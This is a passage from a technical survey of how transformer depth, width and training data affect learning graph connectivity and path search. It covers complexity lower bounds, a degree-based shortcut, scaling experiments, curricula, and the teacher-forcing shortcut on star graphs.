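The machines can join short stretches into longer ones, doubling their length each round. With 16 beads, a stretch of eight links leads back to its starting bead if there are two rings, and to the bead on the opposite side if there is one. Three rounds of doubling produce such a stretch, and in general the method takes about log₂ n rounds. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that every method needs at least a constant times log n rounds, even with a polynomial number of machines, if each machine's memory is limited to n^(1−ε) for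 some fixed ε above zero. The memory limit is needed because a machine that could hold all n links could solve the puzzle on its own.

One ring is connected and two separate rings are not, so any method that decides connectivity also solves the puzzle. If the conjecture is true, a transformer that decides connectivity for diameters up to D needs a number of layers at least proportional to log D. This bound holds if the number of heads times the width stays below D^(1−ε) and D is at least some fixed power of N.

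The conjecture depends on machines having to wait until the next round to follow up on what they receive. *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (2020) notes that it is false in an adaptive version of the model, where a machine can use the result of one lookup to choose the next within the same round. A transformer cannot do this within a layer, since each head fixes its query before it reads anything.

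Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, give a lower bound that needs no conjecture, but it applies only to transformers with a single layer. The three bounds cover different networks:

| Assumption | Layers needed for connectivity | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than one | Heads × width below roughly N |
| TC0 and L differ | More than any fixed number | Any polynomial width |
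| One-versus-two-cycle conjecture | At least proportional to log D | Heads × width below D^(1−ε) |

Both conjectures still appear to be open in late 2026, although AI systems have settled many old problems in complexity theory this year. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October that solve 372 open problems. One of them proves that L = RL = BPL, which means that random coin tosses do not let a computer with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Complexity and Lean* that OpenAI has since released a version of this proof for the proof checker Lean. The proof does not separate L from TC0. Fortnow's selection of the theoretical results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes no title about TC0 and L or about the ring puzzle. Altabaa and colleagues, also writing in October, still mark both kinds of lower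 bound for connectivity as conjectural.

The ring conjecture would be the harder of the two to prove. Clusters can solve every problem in NC1, a class between TC0 and L, in a fixed number of rounds, so a proof that the ring puzzle needs a growing number of rounds would show that the puzzle is outside NC1. Since the puzzle is in L, the proof would also show that TC0 and L differ. *On Solving Problems of Substantially Super-linear Complexity in Nᵒ⁽¹⁾ Rounds* (2026) calls proofs of logarithmic lower bounds for natural problems "highly unlikely".

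### Which graph tasks need which depth

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues extended the comparison with clusters to other graph tasks and sorted them by the size of transformer that is enough to solve them:

| Tasks | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Counting vertices or edges, checking for one edge, counting a vertex's neighbours | 1 | About log N |
| Undirected connectivity | About log N | Any small power of N |
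| Checking for cycles, checking whether a graph is bipartite | About log N | Any small power of N with padding tokens, or slightly above √N without |
| Directed reachability, shortest paths, diameter | About log N | Slightly above √N |
| Counting triangles | About log log N | Any small power of N, with padding tokens for dense graphs |

(A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour.)

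Undirected connectivity is easier here than finding shortest paths, but directed connectivity is in the same class as shortest paths. The classic ordering of path problems ranks connectivity as easier. A parallel algorithm can shrink an undirected graph by merging the two ends of an edge into a single vertex. It can't do that with a one-way edge, because the edge's two ends may reach different parts of the graph.

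Under the ring conjecture, logarithmic depth is also necessary for undirected connectivity, cycle checking and bipartiteness, even with a polynomial number of padding tokens. The minimum depth for the directed tasks is unknown, though it must be about the same for all of them. In 2024, it was unknown whether padding could replace the greater width in these tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction seems to show that it can for directed reachability, at least when the graph is given as a matrix, since it uses a fixed width and n³ padding tokens.

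These shallow solutions depend on attention because it lets any token receive information directly from any other. In a graph neural network, each vertex exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky cite a theorem that, for such a network to decide connectivity, its depth times the square root of its width must grow at least roughly as N^(1/4), so a narrow network needs far more than logarithmic depth.

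### Using width or written steps instead of layers

Merrill and Sabharwal argue that adding layers is by far the most efficient way to solve connectivity on larger graphs, since about log n additional layers are enough. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 for any polynomial width, even with a polynomial number of padding tokens. If TC0 and NL differ, its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to solve connectivity. Such a transformer also stays within TC0 if its chain of thought has only about log n tokens, so under the same assumption it would need a longer one.

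They tested part of this argument by training transformers to track the running product of a sequence of permutations of five items. This is not a graph task, but it too is believed to lie outside TC0. With a width of 512, increasing the depth from 6 to 24 layers raised the length the best models could handle from about 23 permutations to about 310, according to the researchers' fitted curve. With six layers, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 raised that length only from about 9 to about 30. The results agree well with the theory, though the curve for width is based on just four values.

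*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It shows that two attention layers can solve the ring puzzle if the width grows in proportion to n. The puzzle's graph has only n edges, so attention can collect them all in one token, where the feed-forward network can work out the answer. A general graph may have around n² edges, too many for one token, but each row of its adjacency matrix can be compressed into a short random summary. Together, the summaries are enough to decide connectivity with high probability, and the width has to grow only slightly faster than n.

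The two results are compatible because they count depth differently. Merrill and Sabharwal's feed-forward networks have a single hidden layer, while those of Yehudai and colleagues can compute any function of one token's vector. Unless TC0 and L are the same, a feed-forward network with a polynomial number of units needs more layers as the graph grows to decide connectivity by itself. Yehudai and colleagues' construction therefore reduces the number of attention layers but moves the deep computation into the feed-forward network. It also shows how much the lower bound from the ring puzzle depends on limited width, and Yehudai and colleagues call such bounds brittle.

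Not every task allows this trade. One example is checking whether a list of path fragments, each made of two successive edges, can be ordered to form an Eulerian cycle, which uses every edge of a graph exactly once. The input contains both the fragments and the graph, which may have several edges between the same two vertices. If the ring conjecture is true, a transformer of less than logarithmic depth needs nearly n² width for this task. For some input formats, additional layers barely help a narrow network. If each token starts with one row of the adjacency matrix, the product of width, precision, heads and layers must grow in proportion to n for the network to find two vertices with edges in both directions. This bound doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it applies only to that input format. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer that writes out a depth-first search needs a size that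 grows as N² with one layer, but only slightly more than N with two.

Yehudai and colleagues also trained models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer with a width of 125 to ten layers with a width of 40. On graphs with 50 and 100 vertices, all of them decided connectivity about equally well, and the shallow models ran faster. This is weak evidence that width can replace depth, because the test graphs may not have required a long search. A model could classify many random graphs correctly by counting edges or looking for isolated vertices.

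### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All these lower bounds concern the worst case, meaning that any network that is too shallow fails on some graphs. Such a network could still be right about nearly every graph that a particular program generates. Most of the bounds also describe only growth rates, so they do not give the number of layers needed for a specific graph size, such as 41 vertices.

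The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky tested whether it would on a task that chains lookups. The model starts at the last letter of a text, finds that letter's previous occurrence, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this k times. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, then trained models on a mixture of tasks with k from 0 to 16. Models did well up to k = 4 with four layers, k = 8 with five, and k = 16 with six, which matches the formula. The attention patterns also resembled those of the construction. Training can therefore find a solution of logarithmic depth, at least on this task.

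Altabaa and colleagues had much less success with four-layer models on the same task. Their models solved k = 2 only for the shortest inputs and never solved k = 3, although three layers should be enough for both. They trained on at most 65,536 different examples and on one value of k at a time. The earlier study mixed values of k, which may have helped its models learn short chains first and build on them, but neither study tested this.

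The same four-layer models also failed at connectivity on graphs with only eight vertices, both directed and undirected. This is consistent with the theory that connectivity is hard, but the theoretical depth limit probably doesn't explain the failure. No path in such a graph has more than seven edges, and doubling covers eight edges in four layers. The models could not even learn to tell whether a given edge was in the list, which takes only one layer. They learned this only when the researchers trained them to give an answer for every edge, not just a final answer.

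## How training data decides between an algorithm and a shortcut

A network can have enough layers for a search and still fail to learn it. Whether it learns the search often depends on the training graphs. If a shortcut gives the right answer on nearly all of them, learning a real search would hardly lower the training loss.

### Random, star-shaped and balanced graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained separate copies of a six-layer network on three kinds of directed graph, with 883 million examples each.

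The naive distribution consists of random graphs. The program puts the vertices in a row and gives each one up to four incoming edges from vertices to its left, most often one. It then shuffles the labels, picks a start and a goal at random, and discards the graph if no path joins them. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and longer lookaheads are exponentially rarer. A long lookahead requires a long wrong branch that doesn't meet the path to the goal, and branches in a random graph tend to meet. With 41 vertices, lookaheads above 6 are possible but "astronomically unlikely".

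The star distribution consists of star graphs in which the number of chains and their length vary evenly.

For the balanced distribution, the program chooses the lookahead first, so that every value is equally common. It builds a chain of that length from the start to the goal, then adds one or more wrong branches that are at least as long. The result is a star, in which the start has no incoming edge and every other vertex has exactly one. Because a model could exploit such regularities, the program also adds a chain that leads into the start, and extra vertices with up to three edges in and three edges out. It tends to attach these extra vertices to vertices that already have many edges.

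The model trained on naive graphs, which are random, did badly even at lookaheads it had seen, such as 5, despite training on 883 million graphs. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. This may be because every vertex in a star has at most one incoming edge, so the model never had to handle several. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds, even though naive graphs look quite different from its training data.

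### Right on random graphs, wrong on two chains

Ye and colleagues found a sharper failure in undirected connectivity. They trained a two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 vertices, where each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. There are about 10⁵⁷ graphs of this size, so the model could not have memorised them all. On almost every new graph from the same distribution, it correctly classified every pair of vertices as connected or not.

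The share of graphs the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero when it was tested on two separate chains of ten vertices, and on two separate cliques of ten vertices (groups in which every pair shares an edge). This measure is strict, since one wrong pair makes the whole graph count as wrong, but both test graphs are very simple. Trying many training settings and adding layers did not help.

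The longest distance in a ten-vertex chain is nine edges. Two layers are enough to cover that distance, at least in a simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues could analyse exactly.

### Why each layer triples the reach

The simplified model, called a disentangled transformer, has attention but no feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its output to the earlier vectors instead of adding it to them. The model starts with the identity matrix and the adjacency matrix A, which has ones on its diagonal. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ counts the k-step walks from node i to node j, where a step may stay in place, so it is positive exactly when i and j are at most k edges apart.

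If h is the model's current state and n the number of vertices, the next layer computes

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where W holds the learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose W is the identity and h contains Aᵐ. The product h hᵀ then contains Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A²ᵐ, so each vertex attends to all vertices within 2m edges. Each of those has information about vertices another m edges away, and the final multiplication by h copies it, which gives A³ᵐ. The reach therefore grows from 1 edge to 3, 9 and 27.

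Ye and colleagues proved that a model with L layers can solve connectivity on every graph with a diameter up to 3^L. They also proved that if the graphs have at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 vertices, any such model with non-negative weights makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

The proof considers two cases. In the first, some layer wrongly links two vertices from separate pieces of some graph. A few edges are enough to cause this error, so one can keep those edges and arrange the unused vertices in a chain of 3^L + 1 edges. The error survives in the new graph because non-negative weights cannot cancel it. In the second case, no layer makes such a link. Information then travels at most 3^L edges, so the model misses the connection between the ends of the chain.

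Trained models behaved as the theorem predicts. On random graphs with 24 vertices, a two-layer model was at least 99% accurate for connected pairs up to 9 edges apart. On graphs with 64 vertices, a three-layer model was as accurate up to 27 edges. Both were unreliable at longer distances. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 edges.

### Matrix powers or vertex degrees

The two-layer model that failed on the chains therefore had enough capacity for them. To find out what it had learned instead, Ye and colleagues examined weights that treat all vertices alike, since relabelling a graph does not change which vertices are connected. The weight between two vertices can then depend only on whether they are the same vertex, so each block of W is a linear combination of the identity matrix I and the all-ones matrix J. The simplified models came close to this form in training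 without being constrained to it.

The I part, which Ye and colleagues call the algorithmic channel, links two vertices if the same vertex appears in both of their stored sets. It computes the matrix powers described above. The J part, which they call the heuristic channel, ignores which vertices the sets contain and multiplies the sets' totals. In the first layer, it can give vertices i and j the score dᵢ · dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of i plus one. It therefore predicts a path between any two vertices that both have many neighbours. This is a decent guess in random graphs, where such vertices usually belong to the same large component.

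A graph with ten vertices can show where the guess goes wrong. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, vertices 4, 5 and 6 form another, and 7–8–9–10 is a chain.

| Pair | Connected | Degree score | Entry of A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 4 | No | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 |
| 7 and 10 | Yes | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |

The degree score is the same for nodes 1 and 2 as for nodes 1 and 4, although only the first pair is connected. The score is lower for nodes 7 and 10, the ends of the chain, so any threshold low enough to label them as connected would also label the two separate triangles as connected. The matrix power, which takes only one layer, classifies all three pairs correctly.

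The same problem explains the failure on cliques. Every vertex in a ten-vertex clique has nine neighbours, compared with an average of about 1.5 in the training graphs, so the degree rule strongly predicts that the two cliques are connected.

### How distant pairs strengthen the shortcut

Whether training strengthens or weakens the heuristic channel depends on a balance between two sums, averaged over the training graphs:

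Σ(separate pairs) Dᵢⱼ − Σ(connected pairs) Dᵢⱼ · (1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the model's probability that i and j are connected, and Dᵢⱼ is how fast the pair's score rises as the heuristic channel grows. Training shrinks the channel if the result is positive and enlarges it if the result is negative.

A connected pair carries very little weight once the model assigns it a high p. At p = 0.99, the factor (1 − p)/p is about 0.01. The algorithmic channel cannot reach connected pairs more than 3^L edges apart, so their p stays low unless the heuristic channel raises it. At p = 0.01, the factor is 99, and one such connected pair can outweigh 99 unconnected pairs with the same D.

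Both channels grow at first because the model's predictions are still uncertain even for neighbouring vertices. In a one-layer model, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, training on graphs within the model's capacity tends to shrink the heuristic channel, because the remaining errors are mostly false connections between separate pieces of a graph. Training on connected graphs beyond that capacity enlarges the channel.

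This fits the 20-vertex experiment only loosely, because hardly any of its training graphs are connected. With an edge probability of 0.08, about four vertices in an average graph have no edges. The pressure towards the shortcut would have to come from distant pairs within one large component. A shortest path of ten edges passes through eleven of the twenty vertices, so only a minority of the graphs contain a pair that far apart. They could still matter, perhaps because of their large weight in the second sum.

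Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, found a similar bias in a model that applies a single attention layer K times. At the end of training, its output is a weighted average of the real graph computation and a matrix that treats all pairs alike. The real computation has the weight

κ / (κ + δ)

where κ is the average number of separate components beyond the first, and δ is the average squared error that remains after K loops. If κ is 4 and δ is 1, a fifth of the output is the same for every pair. What the model cannot work out in K loops therefore pushes it towards connecting everything, even without a rule about degrees.

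### Training only on graphs within capacity

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose leaving out training graphs with a diameter above 3^L. In a one-layer simplified model trained on eight-vertex graphs, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights (measured by their squared size) to nearly 100% and kept the heuristic channel from growing.

The remedy also worked for the standard two-layer transformer. After training only on 20-vertex graphs with diameters up to 9, it could solve the two-chain graphs and did better on the two cliques. The test chains were no longer than the longest distances in training, so the model had generalised to a new shape of graph but not to a greater distance.

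Training on graphs that were too easy also caused problems. The one-layer model has a capacity of diameter 3. When Ye and colleagues trained it on diameters up to 2, it solved pairs of short chains but failed on slightly longer ones that were still within its capacity. When they trained it on diameters up to 4, it struggled on both. A training limit of 3 gave the best results overall.

A few graphs beyond capacity in the training data did not harm the simplified model, which still solved every two-chain test when the algorithmic channel made up more than about 90% of the weights. It remains unclear how many such graphs would harm the standard transformer.

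Another approach makes degrees useless as a clue. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a benchmark that pairs a random 20-vertex tree with a relabeled copy. The model receives a root in the first tree and two candidate vertices, one in the same tree and the other its counterpart in the copy. Both candidates have the same depth and the same number of edges in and out, so comparing these numbers gives only 50% accuracy. Unlike filtering by diameter, this approach doesn't require knowing the model's capacity.

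### What the theory assumes

The upper limit of 3^L and the analysis of training both assume non-negative weights. Real transformers also have negative weights, which could cancel a false connection. Ye and colleagues left the weights unconstrained in their experiments and still found the same limits, so this assumption may not matter much. The condition on graph size matters more, because the proof of the upper limit requires at least 9, 23 and 65 vertices for one, two and three layers. The 24-vertex graphs meet this condition, but the 8-, 20- and 64-vertex graphs are slightly too small for the proof to cover.

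The symmetry assumption is reasonable for random graphs with random labels. If labels carried information about the graph, a model could learn other shortcuts that dividing the weights into two channels would not capture.

The input format is a more serious limitation. Each token starts with a complete row of the adjacency matrix, which lists all of its vertex's neighbours. A language model that reads a shuffled list of edges has to gather these first. Even the "standard" transformer in this study takes the matrix as input, and it uses ReLU instead of softmax in its attention. The exact factor of three and the remedy may therefore not carry over to an ordinary language model.

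The theorem about training is also conditional. It shows that the heuristic channel disappears if the first sum outweighs the second, but not that filtering the data by diameter always makes the first sum outweigh the second. The main evidence that filtering has this effect comes from the experiments.

### Hard examples within reach

Saparov and colleagues had to add hard examples before their model learned to search, while Ye and colleagues had to remove them. The results are consistent because "hard" means something different in each study. The longest lookahead in Saparov and colleagues' balanced distribution is 20, and six layers of path merging can cover 32 edges, so even the hardest examples are within the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues removed only graphs that their model could not solve by search, and they also found that the model needed examples up to the limit of what it could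 solve.

Models trained on easier graphs generalised little beyond them. Saparov's second model, trained on lookaheads up to 12, was reliable only up to about 14, although its six layers could in principle reach further. Ye's one-layer model failed to generalise from diameters of 2 to distances of 3. The most useful training data seem to go up to the limit of what the network can compute, but not beyond it.

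However, this has not been tested on a single task. Saparov's model always receives a reachable goal, so it never has to decide whether two vertices are connected, and the degree rule does not apply in the same form. A direct test would be to train a four-layer model, which can reach 8 edges by merging, on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20. If Ye's explanation carries over, training on the examples the model cannot solve should make it worse at the ones it can.

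Keeping training problems within the model's capacity may not be enough either. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained a small pretrained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose the next step of a proof, which is equivalent to choosing the next vertex on a path. When they drew lookaheads evenly from 1 to 256 from the start, accuracy levelled off at about 45%. When they started with lookaheads up to 8 and raised the limit by 8 each time the model reached 98% accuracy, it reached 98% on the full range with the same compute.

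The order of the examples is a more likely explanation for this difference than depth, since nine layers of ideal merging would cover 256 edges and Qwen3-0.6B has 28. The gradual version also started with fewer labels and added more as the lookahead grew, which helped. The steps had to be small. When the limit rose by 64 at a time, the model got stuck at 128.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that easy examples can be essential when a model writes out its steps and training rewards only the final answer. If every training example requires a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph, the simplified transformer in the proof barely changes from its initialization, even after exponentially long training.

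## What happens to learning as graphs grow

A six-layer transformer trained on balanced data learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also tests how learning changes as graphs grow, and whether a larger model makes up for the added difficulty.

### Fourteen runs at each graph size

In the first experiment, Saparov and colleagues fixed the network at eight layers and a hidden size of 16. They raised the maximum size of the balanced training graphs from 9 to 49 vertices in steps of two, training 14 copies with different random seeds at each size. A run counted as successful if the model reached 99.5% accuracy on its training distribution within 236 million examples.

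The share of successful runs fell as the graphs grew, until almost none succeeded. The lowest loss that any successful model achieved on random test graphs also rose with graph size, at an increasing rate.

The falling share of successful runs applies to a fixed training budget, and a larger budget might give a different curve. The six-layer model that mastered 41 vertices trained on 883 million examples, nearly four times as many as each model in this experiment. Both budgets come to roughly 900,000 updates, but that model used batches of 1,024 examples, while limited GPU memory kept the batches here to 256. Fourteen runs are also too few to distinguish a very low success rate from a moderate one. If each run had a 19% chance of success, all 14 would still fail about one time in twenty.

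### Wider models on graphs with 31 vertices

The second experiment kept the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and compared four models of increasing width, with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The larger models needed fewer examples to reach a first plateau, where the loss is near 1. But model size had no discernible relation to the amount of training needed to get from there to the full solution. The extra parameters also increased the compute needed for each example, without a clear benefit.

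The researchers show only four seeds for each model size, and results varied a great deal between seeds. The comparison could therefore easily miss a moderate advantage for the larger models, though probably not a very large one.

The network in these experiments is unusual because it uses one-hot codes and has no causal mask. Saparov and colleagues therefore repeated both experiments with decoder-only transformers, which have a causal mask, and gave them learned embeddings and rotary positions, as in many current language models. These models also struggled with larger graphs, and making them wider did not help either. However, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that Saparov's group did not test decoder-only models on star graphs.

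Another version replaced each edge with a conditional sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". The model received a starting proposition and had to give the next step in the proof of a goal proposition. Learning again became harder as the graphs grew, especially in terms of the compute required. Each word and punctuation mark is a token, so one edge takes about twelve tokens instead of three, which probably explains much of the extra compute.

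| What varied | Range | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph size | 9 to 49 vertices | 14 | Successful runs fall towards zero |
| Model size, 31 vertices | 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters | 4 | No clear effect on reaching the full solution |
| Graph size, decoder-only | 9 to 49 vertices | 2 | Similar difficulty |
| Model size, decoder-only, 31 vertices | 2.2 to 60.4 million parameters | 2 | No clear benefit |
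| Graph size, sentences of logic | 6 to 30 vertices | 5 | Similar difficulty, steeper in compute |

### A plateau and then a drop

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct vertex, so a loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37%. A model could reach this level by finding the vertices directly after the start and guessing among two or three of them. The loss then stays nearly flat for a long time. In some runs it suddenly drops as the model learns to search, while in others it stays nearly flat until training ends.

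In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for such plateaus based on the cycle task, their version of the one-ring-or-two puzzle. The graph has 2n vertices arranged in one cycle or two, and the model must determine whether two given vertices are connected. If there is one cycle, the two vertices are always n edges apart.

Any n−1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model that combines fewer than n edges can do no better than chance. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and here it has no partial solution to improve. Abbe and colleagues call the number of tokens that a model must combine to beat chance the globality degree. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn a task only if this number stays constant as the input grows.

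They proved the negative half of the conjecture for a variant with one cycle or three. Under technical assumptions about the network and its training, no transformer of polynomial size learns that variant efficiently, so a larger model within that limit would not help. In their experiments with GPT-2-style models of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, the training required grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed to learn the task when n was 7 (14 vertices) or more, even after 100,000 updates on 512 new examples each.

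This only partly explains the plateau in Saparov's experiments. Every example in the cycle task has the same difficulty, whereas the balanced data include lookaheads of 1, 2 and 3. Even a short search lowers the loss on those graphs, so the model can improve in small steps during training.

### Layers, width or optimisation

A network might fail on larger graphs because it has too few layers to cover the distances, because its vectors are too narrow to hold the sets of reachable vertices, or because training does not find weights that would work.

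Too few layers cannot be the reason. The lookahead in a graph with 49 vertices is at most 24. Path merging can cover 32 edges in six layers, and the networks had eight. This also rules out Ye and colleagues' explanation for the degree shortcut, that training on graphs beyond a model's capacity pushes it away from the real algorithm. More layers might still make a solution easier to find, but the model-size experiment did not test this because it varied width rather than depth.

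Width is an unlikely cause at 31 vertices, where the largest model had 67 times as many parameters as the smallest and showed no clear advantage. The graph-size experiment did not hold the full width constant either. The one-hot codes need a number for every label and position, so the vectors got longer as the graphs grew. Wide models on graphs well above 31 vertices remain untested. (When a single graph is stored in the weights, Roy and Saparov found that wider models do learn connectivity better on grids, with no comparable gain on separate chains.)

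The remaining explanation is optimisation, and the most direct evidence for it is the variation between seeds. If one network learns the task and another with the same layers and width does not, the second had enough capacity but did not learn to use it. For the sizes at which no run succeeded, the evidence of sufficient capacity is the six-layer model that mastered 41 vertices. These results do not explain why training stalls.

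### Objections to the conclusion

Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not give them robust search abilities, and that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training. Writing out the search step by step did not remove the difficulty on larger graphs either. They acknowledge that *much* larger models might acquire the ability, and that curriculum learning, which moves from easy to hard examples, might help.

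The trend was flat across four small models, the largest of which had about 60 million parameters. Current language models have billions, and the trend is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. Extrapolating that far is especially risky here because the ability appears suddenly after a long plateau.

Another weakness is that all the experiments used one optimiser, Sophia, with the same learning rate for every model. The best learning rate often depends on a model's width, so a poorly chosen rate could have cancelled out an advantage of the larger models. None of the later studies discussed here repeats the experiment with a different optimiser.

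The objection that the training data were too hard throughout is less convincing, because the balanced data included easy examples from the first batch to the last, many of them with small graphs. However, there was never a training period with only easy examples, and later work has tested this objection the most.

### Easy problems first

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* compares the two ways of using easy examples on a related task. A model learns facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and then answers questions that chain two, three or four of them, in a single forward pass. With 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for chains of two. Chains of three took ten times as many, and chains of four a hundred times as many. Accuracy on chains of four rose abruptly, from 6.3% with 1 million training questions to 100% with 2 million.

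Mixing in the shorter questions from the start did little, and chains of four still needed 100 times the base amount of training data. Five times was enough when the model trained on chains of two first, then added chains of three, and then four. Both methods used the same shorter questions and the same number of training steps, so the order made the difference. Tests during training showed that the early layers learned to look up the first fact in the first stage and that later stages added lookups on top of it, which may explain why the order mattered.

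The curriculum slowed the growth in data but did not stop it. Chains of three still needed twice the base amount, though only twice. Without a curriculum, the problem also persisted in models with up to 770 million parameters. However, much of the growth came from the number of possible combinations of relations. With the first two relations fixed, the base amount was enough even for chains of four. A graph in a prompt has only one kind of edge, so these growth rates may not apply to path-finding.

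Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove a similar advantage for a task that also resembles path merging. The prompt contains k permutations σ₁, …, σₖ of N items, and the weights must learn k hidden ones, π₁, …, πₖ. Given an item x, the model has to output

σₖ(πₖ( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … )).

If k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can solve a task of length k by repeated doubling, so k = 16 takes five layers. Learning the weights from data is much harder. If every training example has length k, any learner that relies on averages over the data needs a number of examples, or an amount of computation, that is exponential in k. Gradient descent is usually analysed as a learner of this kind. If the training data also include lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, the number of examples and the amount of computation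 needed both become polynomial in k.

This proof holds whether the shorter examples come first or all lengths are mixed. In the experiment with chained facts, mixing hardly helped, and mixed lookaheads did not prevent the failures in Saparov's experiments. The results are compatible, because a polynomial amount of training can still be far too much in practice, and the proof concerns a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks. The proof's lower bound also depends on the hidden permutations, which have no counterpart when the whole graph is in the prompt.

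The proofs that transformers can learn a step-by-step search method through training also rely on carefully chosen data. Yang and colleagues train the model until it has learned one-level trees, then freeze most of its weights and train only the rest on two-level trees. Ma and Sojoudi use a symmetrical curriculum and keep the first layer fixed, so it remains open whether a model could learn both layers at once on more varied graphs.

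Huang, Nickell and colleagues ran the closest test of a curriculum on Saparov's task. Qwen3-0.6B mastered lookaheads up to 256 only when they raised the maximum lookahead gradually. A lookahead of 256 requires a graph with at least 513 vertices, about ten times as many as the largest graphs in Saparov's scaling experiments.

### Does the conclusion stand?

The claim that greater size alone does not produce robust search has held up so far. Qwen3-0.6B has about ten times as many parameters as Saparov's largest model, was already pretrained, and still stalled when the lookaheads were mixed from the start. This is one model with one compute budget, so it does not settle what a model with many billions of parameters would do. (Xu and colleagues study larger language models, but on star graphs.)

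Transformers can learn to search large graphs in a single forward pass, since the same model did so when the training examples came in a better order. The obstacle is therefore mainly in how the models are trained, which agrees with the evidence from the random seeds and with the suggestion about curricula in the original paper.

It is unclear how much of the later success depended on pretraining or on the larger model. Researchers could test this by repeating the 14-seed experiment with the same eight-layer network and 236 million examples, but raising the lookahead gradually. If most runs then succeeded at 49 vertices, neither pretraining nor a larger model would be necessary for graphs of that size.

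## Learning to look ahead from the final answer alone

When the training graphs range from easy to hard, a model can learn to search one step at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph test has no easy graphs. Every graph in a training set has the same number of chains, all of the same length, and the goal is always at the end of one of them. Choosing the first vertex always requires a lookahead equal to the length of the chains. Models trained on such graphs often never learn to make that choice, even though it only requires repeating one simple lookup.

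### The Clever Hans shortcut

Ordinary next-token training uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct path so far at every step. In the two-chain graph with goal 9, the model can therefore copy every vertex from 3 to 9 out of the edge list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but stopped tapping its hoof when it noticed its coach's involuntary cues.

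The shortcut hurts learning because predicting the later vertices could have taught the model to work backwards from the goal. If the model couldn't see the earlier steps, it could find 8 by stepping back one edge from the goal, 7 by stepping back two, and so on to 2 by stepping back seven. Each prediction would add one lookup to a method the model had already learned. With teacher forcing, the model needs to work backwards only to predict vertex 2.

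Learning seven lookups from vertex 2 alone is much harder. If one lookup goes wrong, the model ends up at the wrong vertex, and getting the other six right does not improve its answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training then becomes a blind search through combinations of operations. With ten candidate operations for each of the seven lookups, there would be ten million combinations. They acknowledge that the search would be much shorter if the model tended to repeat the same operation at every step.

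They tested this on 200,000 graphs per setting, with labels drawn from 100 values. The results for GPT-2 large, a pretrained language model, show how much depends on the form of the training:

| Chains | Lookahead | Guessing | Standard training | Earlier steps hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
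| 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Under standard training, the model did no better than picking a chain at random. The same was true of a small transformer trained from scratch and of Mamba, which has a different architecture, so the failure is not specific to transformers.

To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first step. In the two-chain graph, for example, this could be vertex 10 when the goal is 9. The models followed the chosen chain to its end almost every time, except on graphs with 20 chains.

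The researchers call the variant with hidden steps teacherless training. It replaces the earlier vertices with a meaningless token, so the model has to produce the whole path from the graph and the goal. GPT-2 large learned this on several kinds of graph, and its accuracy rose first on the later vertices, as expected if it was working backwards from the goal. But it failed completely on the longest chains and on graphs with 20 chains. The small transformer learned only the easiest graphs, and Mamba learned none. Hiding the steps removes the shortcut but makes the training data much harder to fit.

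Writing the path backwards worked nearly everywhere, because each vertex is then a single lookup from the one before.

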